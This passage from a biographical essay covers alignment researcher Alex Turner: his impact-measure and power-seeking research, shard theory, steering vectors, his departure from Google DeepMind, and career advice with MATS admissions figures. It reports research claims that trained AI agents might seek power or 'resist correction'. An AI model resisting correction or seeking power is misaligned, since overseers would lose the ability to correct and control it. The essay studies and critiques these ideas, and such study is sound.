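In the comments, he explained that he dismissed AUP because it changes the reward, but nobody knows how to ensure that a trained system comes to care about what its reward is meant to encourage. Anyone who did know, he argued, could do far more useful things than limit an agent's impact. He also thought AUP would make systems much less competitive. He had raised a related worry on AXRP, where he compared impact to a knob that he expected companies to keep turning up to get more out of their systems.

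One commenter, who had praised AUP in earlier papers, replied that a tool can be useful without solving the whole problem. Later work supports this a little. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's estimates of ability with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives guarantees about the long-run rate of bad outcomes. The idea is still in use, though for a more modest purpose than Turner had in mind in 2018. By 2024 he found the old examples quaint. He thought a robot built on a language model might break a vase through clumsiness, but probably not by taking "clean the room" too literally.

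Krakovna, who posts on LessWrong as Vika, agreed with Turner about impact measures and had given them up herself, but she defended his work on power. When Turner asked whether it was plausible that alignment would turn out to have depended on that work, she said it was, because other researchers might use his formal definitions to design systems without power-seeking incentives. She had also often sent the power-seeking paper to colleagues at DeepMind, especially those working on reinforcement learning, because they found a formal NeurIPS paper more persuasive than the older essays.

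Her point about persuasion is a convincing account of what works on machine learning researchers. But if the paper persuades them, it is more important that they don't take it to prove more than it does, and this came to bother Turner most. The paper treats the reward function as the agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that adjusts the network during training. A network can earn high reward without trying to get it, because it may have learned something else that happened to work. Turner and Tadepalli had already acknowledged this in a footnote in 2022. By October 2024 Turner sometimes fantasised about retracting the first power-seeking paper, in case it misled people into thinking that optimal policies are a good guide to what training produces. Vika has since agreed that reward functions are not the best way to describe possible goals.

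The philosopher David Thorstad also challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments for AI risk in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. People use instrumental convergence to argue that AI systems will seek power, and that alignment is hard because it is difficult to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

Turner himself was not always careful about what his theorems imply for real systems. In 2021 he told Filan that the power-seeking paper should not, on its own, change anyone's view of real-world risk much. A year later, the abstract of his dissertation presented his theorems as evidence that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". The second paper had dropped the assumption of optimality in the meantime, which explains some of the change. But the forecast depends on which settings training will select, and counting the possible settings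 doesn't show that. The theorems answer one common objection by showing that power-seeking needs no human-like drive, but they don't establish how likely it is in any system that people actually build.

After the PhD, Turner returned to CHAI as a postdoctoral researcher. With Quintin Pope he developed shard theory, which describes people and trained networks as having many motivations rather than one fixed goal, with different situations activating different motivations. In 2023 he turned to experiments and helped popularise steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its internal activations while it runs. By that November he was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In early 2026 he campaigned inside the company against a Pentagon contract without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and drafted 25 pages of alternative terms. News of a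 signed deal came out in late April, and he left because of it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on 15 July 2026, he argues that the contract's ethical language is not binding. He was unemployed when the essay appeared and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He has also published a general version of his draft terms for other AI companies to use.

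## What would he do differently, and can others follow his path?

By the end of his PhD, Turner wished he had changed research topics sooner. But in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* he put three social mistakes first, because he thought caring about his standing among other researchers had distracted him from the problem he had changed fields to work on. He noticed one of these mistakes by the summer of 2021 and the other two only in the spring of 2022, shortly before he wrote the post.

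### The social mistakes

Turner wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, three alignment researchers who also knew a lot about subjects such as general relativity and thermodynamics. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly out of curiosity, but also because he felt he was in debt until he knew as much as they did. Working through a list of prerequisites also kept him from feeling adrift, because it gave him an obvious next step. He thinks he could have stopped studying this way in 2018 if he had been more honest with himself.

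He also worried about looking foolish. He started out insecure about his credentials, so he tried to earn respect first, since other people's feedback was a better guide than his own taste. Over time he came to worry about upvotes and about leaving any claim open to attack. His example of breaking this habit is from 2022, when Quintin Pope brought him the ideas that became shard theory. Pope had asked why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves by stimulating the reward circuits of their own brains. Evolution can't have prepared people for that temptation, so how people come to resist it might hold a lesson for AI.

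After a few days Turner noticed that he expected Pope to be broadly right but wasn't letting himself think so, because believing that anyone could solve alignment seemed insufficiently sceptical. He thought there was about a 5% chance that the theory marked a fairly short path to a solution, and decided that this was enough to justify publicising it quickly, even though he would most likely end up looking a little silly. With his old attitude, he would have waited until he understood every part and considered the delay prudent.

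Turner's third mistake was deferring to high-status people. When one of their comments confused him, he skipped the confusing part and assumed he had misread it. To show how he reads now, he describes reading, in a passage about Ivan Pavlov's experiments, that dogs don't have to learn to salivate at the sight of food. He doubted this because dogs would have to be born able to recognise food. He searched for about eight minutes and found Pavlov's own lectures, which describe puppies raised only on milk. The puppies did not salivate when they first saw bread or meat.

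One commenter pointed out that this doesn't settle the matter, because a dog could be born with a reflex to salivate at whatever it takes to be food and have to learn only which things those are. Turner replied that he didn't think genes could build that reflex either. Doubting a summary of Pavlov doesn't hurt anyone's standing in alignment, but telling a respected colleague that they have made a simple error is harder. Pope wrote in the comments that people in that position tend either to assume the colleague is right or, to avoid being insulting, to invent a more complicated mistake. Turner admits that disagreeing with people he respects still makes him anxious.

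The way he became more independent is also awkward. In the comments, Yudkowsky congratulated him on acquiring more "dignity", and Turner thanked him for online fiction that had shown him how much he could improve his own thinking. Another reader said Yudkowsky's remark had a strong cult vibe. That is harsh, but Turner may have been more independent of his chemistry advisor in 2018 than he was of his new colleagues afterwards, since defying an expert takes less courage when a community of friends already agrees with you.

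Turner mostly wished he had expected more from himself, but he was also proud of a good deal. He had learned a lot of mathematics despite feeling sheepish about it at first, and he still admired his earlier willingness to be expelled rather than miss the internship. He had also become better at getting unstuck. When a commenter asked how, he listed about twenty tactics, such as guessing what he would eventually decide to do and doing it right away, or arguing that the problem couldn't be solved and then looking for the flaw in the argument.

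### Whether they were mistakes

Shlegeris, who works at the safety group Redwood Research, replied that he felt bad about some of his own actions related to the first mistake. He loves science and often uses scientific analogies in his research, but he guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful to him per hour. When he tells Christiano about one of these analogies, Christiano usually already knows the same fact from mathematics or computer science. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had learned a lot of physics, had told Shlegeris it hadn't helped his research much. Shlegeris would advise young people to lean towards subjects relevant to their goals, but to spend some time on whatever excites them because they will learn it much more efficiently. He didn't want anyone to study science out of fear of being judged for not knowing it.

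This is the experience of only three people, but it is useful because it comes from someone Turner had tried to imitate. It counts more against studying topology than against studying statistics or reinforcement learning, and it doesn't count against real analysis, which Turner used constantly. Shlegeris's point about excitement also helps explain when the reading went wrong. Turner was having a wonderful time with his textbooks in early 2018, but studying became a problem when he kept at it to make up for an imagined shortfall.

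Another commenter, who had also been through a PhD, doubted that Turner had made any social mistakes. The commenter said that people start a PhD as students and end it as independent researchers, and that Turner had described this change as if he should have skipped being a student. Alignment now has some established knowledge, the commenter argued, and the people worth catching up with tend to know it. New researchers also need credibility, and wanting to impress the teacher works well at the start. The commenter saw the episode with Pope as a success, because Turner had carefully built up a reputation and then used some of it on an idea he thought was important. The commenter worried most that beginners would read the post and do the opposite from the first day.

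The argument about credibility is strong, and Turner's own experience supports it. His first grant depended partly on other researchers' enthusiasm for his work, so he might have had to keep teaching if he had cared less about what they thought.

On deference, the commenter reasons that a confused beginner has usually misunderstood, while a confused expert has more often found someone else's error. That is probably right, but Turner's complaint was that he didn't let himself consider that the error might be someone else's. A student who thinks they have probably misread a paper can still write down the objection and ask someone about it. This takes little effort, and a student who never checks won't notice when their objections become more likely to be right.

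Turner may also have judged himself too harshly because he had just found a theory that made him optimistic, and his earlier caution looked like cowardice by comparison. Alignment is still unsolved, which is unsurprising given his own 5% estimate. Risking some of his reputation on the theory was still reasonable, but a student without a reputation could not have drawn the same attention to it.

### What others can copy

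Turner warned in *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* that good advice for his past self might not be good for his readers. Still, some of what he did in 2018 should suit almost anyone. People can apply before they feel ready, look for flaws in their own idea before they show it to others, and ask for advice before they leave a post. These steps are also fairly safe, since people lose only a few weeks if the application is rejected, the idea fails, or a friend talks them out of leaving.

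His circumstances are harder to copy. He already had a PhD place, so he could leave his lab and remain a student. He also had contacts through CFAR, and the field was small enough for a newcomer to win an internship with a twenty-minute idea.

In 2019 Turner advised a reader in Australia who had enjoyed *Swimming Upstream* to work on alignment in his free time, make proposals that showed original thinking, and then find money to do it full-time. Turner also said he had picked his thesis committee for professors who were easy to get along with and likely to be open to long-term concerns. The reader had children to support, and a PhD stipend in Australia would have paid a quarter of his salary. He hoped to persuade his employer to fund the degree, and otherwise planned to do research part-time for five years until the children had grown up. He could follow Turner's advice about free time and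 proposals, but he couldn't afford to ignore funding.

It is also hard to know how often this path fails, because people who take the same risk and get nowhere seldom write about it. Their stories are much less likely to become advice than those of people who are glad they tried. In a comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, one person remembers reading the career advice group 80,000 Hours in 2017 and feeling obviously unqualified for alignment work, but is glad to have tried anyway. Another comment commiserates with someone who did not make it as a safety researcher.

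*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* is a partial exception. It describes the writer's disappointing stint in MATS, a mentored research programme then called SERI MATS. He had applied to whichever mentors he could and wasn't very excited about the work. He didn't have a project early on, and he spent time trying to fix his weak mathematics instead of building on his strength in engineering. Turner's mathematics was shaky at first too, but he enjoyed the subject and moved into theoretical research that needed it. An engineer who wants to run experiments could waste time by copying Turner's reading list.

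People still recommend Turner's posts to newcomers. A January 2023 list of links for getting into AI safety and the July 2024 guide *ML Safety Research Advice* both link to *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. In July 2025, someone linked to *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* in a Q&A with career advisors on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many of the other posts that link to *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* are about flashcards and textbooks, so his influence on how people study is easier to trace than his influence on whether they change careers. The links also don't show whether anyone who took his advice succeeded.

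### Getting in now

CHAI still takes interns. *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a listing with a deadline in October 2025, invites applications from people with a background in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or a related field. Research experience helps, but CHAI doesn't require it. Each intern works on a project with a mentor, and most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author. The programme is small, and CHAI has published profiles of ten possible mentors.

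MATS is much larger and has published more about its selection. Turner mentored several cohorts there, and MATS's *Alex Turner* credits his fellows' projects with introducing steering vectors. Some of his later fellows worked on gradient routing, a way of training a network so that chosen data changes only chosen parts of it. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures for the summer 2026 cohort:

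| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Competition has grown. The four cohorts before this one each drew between 878 and 1,454 completed applications, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

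With the record he had in January 2018, Turner might have struggled in this process. In the summer 2026 round, language models scored the applications before mentors reviewed them. Research skills made up half of the score in the track for experimental research, which attracted the most applicants. MATS multiplied that half by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the projects on offer, and two years of computational chemistry would probably have counted as distant. His proposal and his experiments would have helped, but he had no publications or mentors in the field.

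He might have done better in the MATS theory track. For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS gave applicants for experimental research one or two standardised tests, while theory applicants could go straight to choosing mentors. Some mentors also ask for a research proposal, as CHAI did in 2018.

A rejection is fairly weak evidence about a person's ability, because the selection is noisy. MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings of the fellows and found that the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rate only the people who got in, so these figures miss some of what the applications could have predicted. A standard coding test predicted who would be admitted, but not how highly mentors would rate them. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent signal, and references from AI safety organisations carried more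 weight than other references. Contacts like those Turner made through CFAR are therefore probably still an advantage.

It therefore makes sense to apply early and, if necessary, again. In MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of the people who had applied before and 6.2% of first-timers. Among those who reached the mentors in the experimental track, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. Some of this gap is self-selection, since people who came close are more likely to try again. But MATS says that earlier applications don't count against anyone and that it regularly accepts people who have applied many times.

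The funding is better than what Turner could count on. The winter 2027 programme offers a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 of computing. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. About 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts got it, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

MATS also reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That is a high share, but it's unclear how much MATS contributed, because it picks people who already want such jobs and look likely to get them, and it has no comparison with similar applicants it turned down. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Only 123 people responded, and successful alumni were more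 likely to do so.

A PhD is a less obvious way into AI alignment than it used to be. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that academic computer science isn't set up to support the computing and engineering needed to train the largest models. *College life with short AGI timelines* counts about ten students in Boston who dropped out or took leave over three years because they expected AI to match people soon. Turner took less of a risk, since he kept his place at the university. His research also needed little computing, because he could draw his examples on a whiteboard. The case against a PhD is weaker for someone with similar interests, and MATS still recommends a master's or PhD in AI safety to people who can find a strong supervisor.

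MATS otherwise advises applicants to do their own research projects, improve their programming and publish what they find. Some mentors now select people by watching them do research. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, starts with an exploration phase in which candidates do short research projects, and most don't advance beyond it. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he says that eight to ten of those who didn't advance in one cohort turned their projects into papers with his help, and five found other mentors. Starting with research is closer to what Turner did than his textbook reviews suggest, because he had his proposal before he had finished much of the reading. A newcomer can do a small project first and use it to decide which books to read.

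### What AI research agents change

AI agents can now code and run small experiments, and every applicant can use them. This makes the first part of Turner's 2018 application, where he chose a problem and worked out what a solution would have to look like, more valuable relative to the second, where he tested his idea. Letting AI write the application does not help, since MATS found that reviewers tended to penalise text that a detector marked as AI-written.

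Newcomers still have to learn which problems are worth choosing, and at first Turner didn't trust his own taste either. AI agents could speed up that learning by letting a student test ten ideas in the time Turner took to test one, but the student would still need someone experienced to say which ideas were worth testing.
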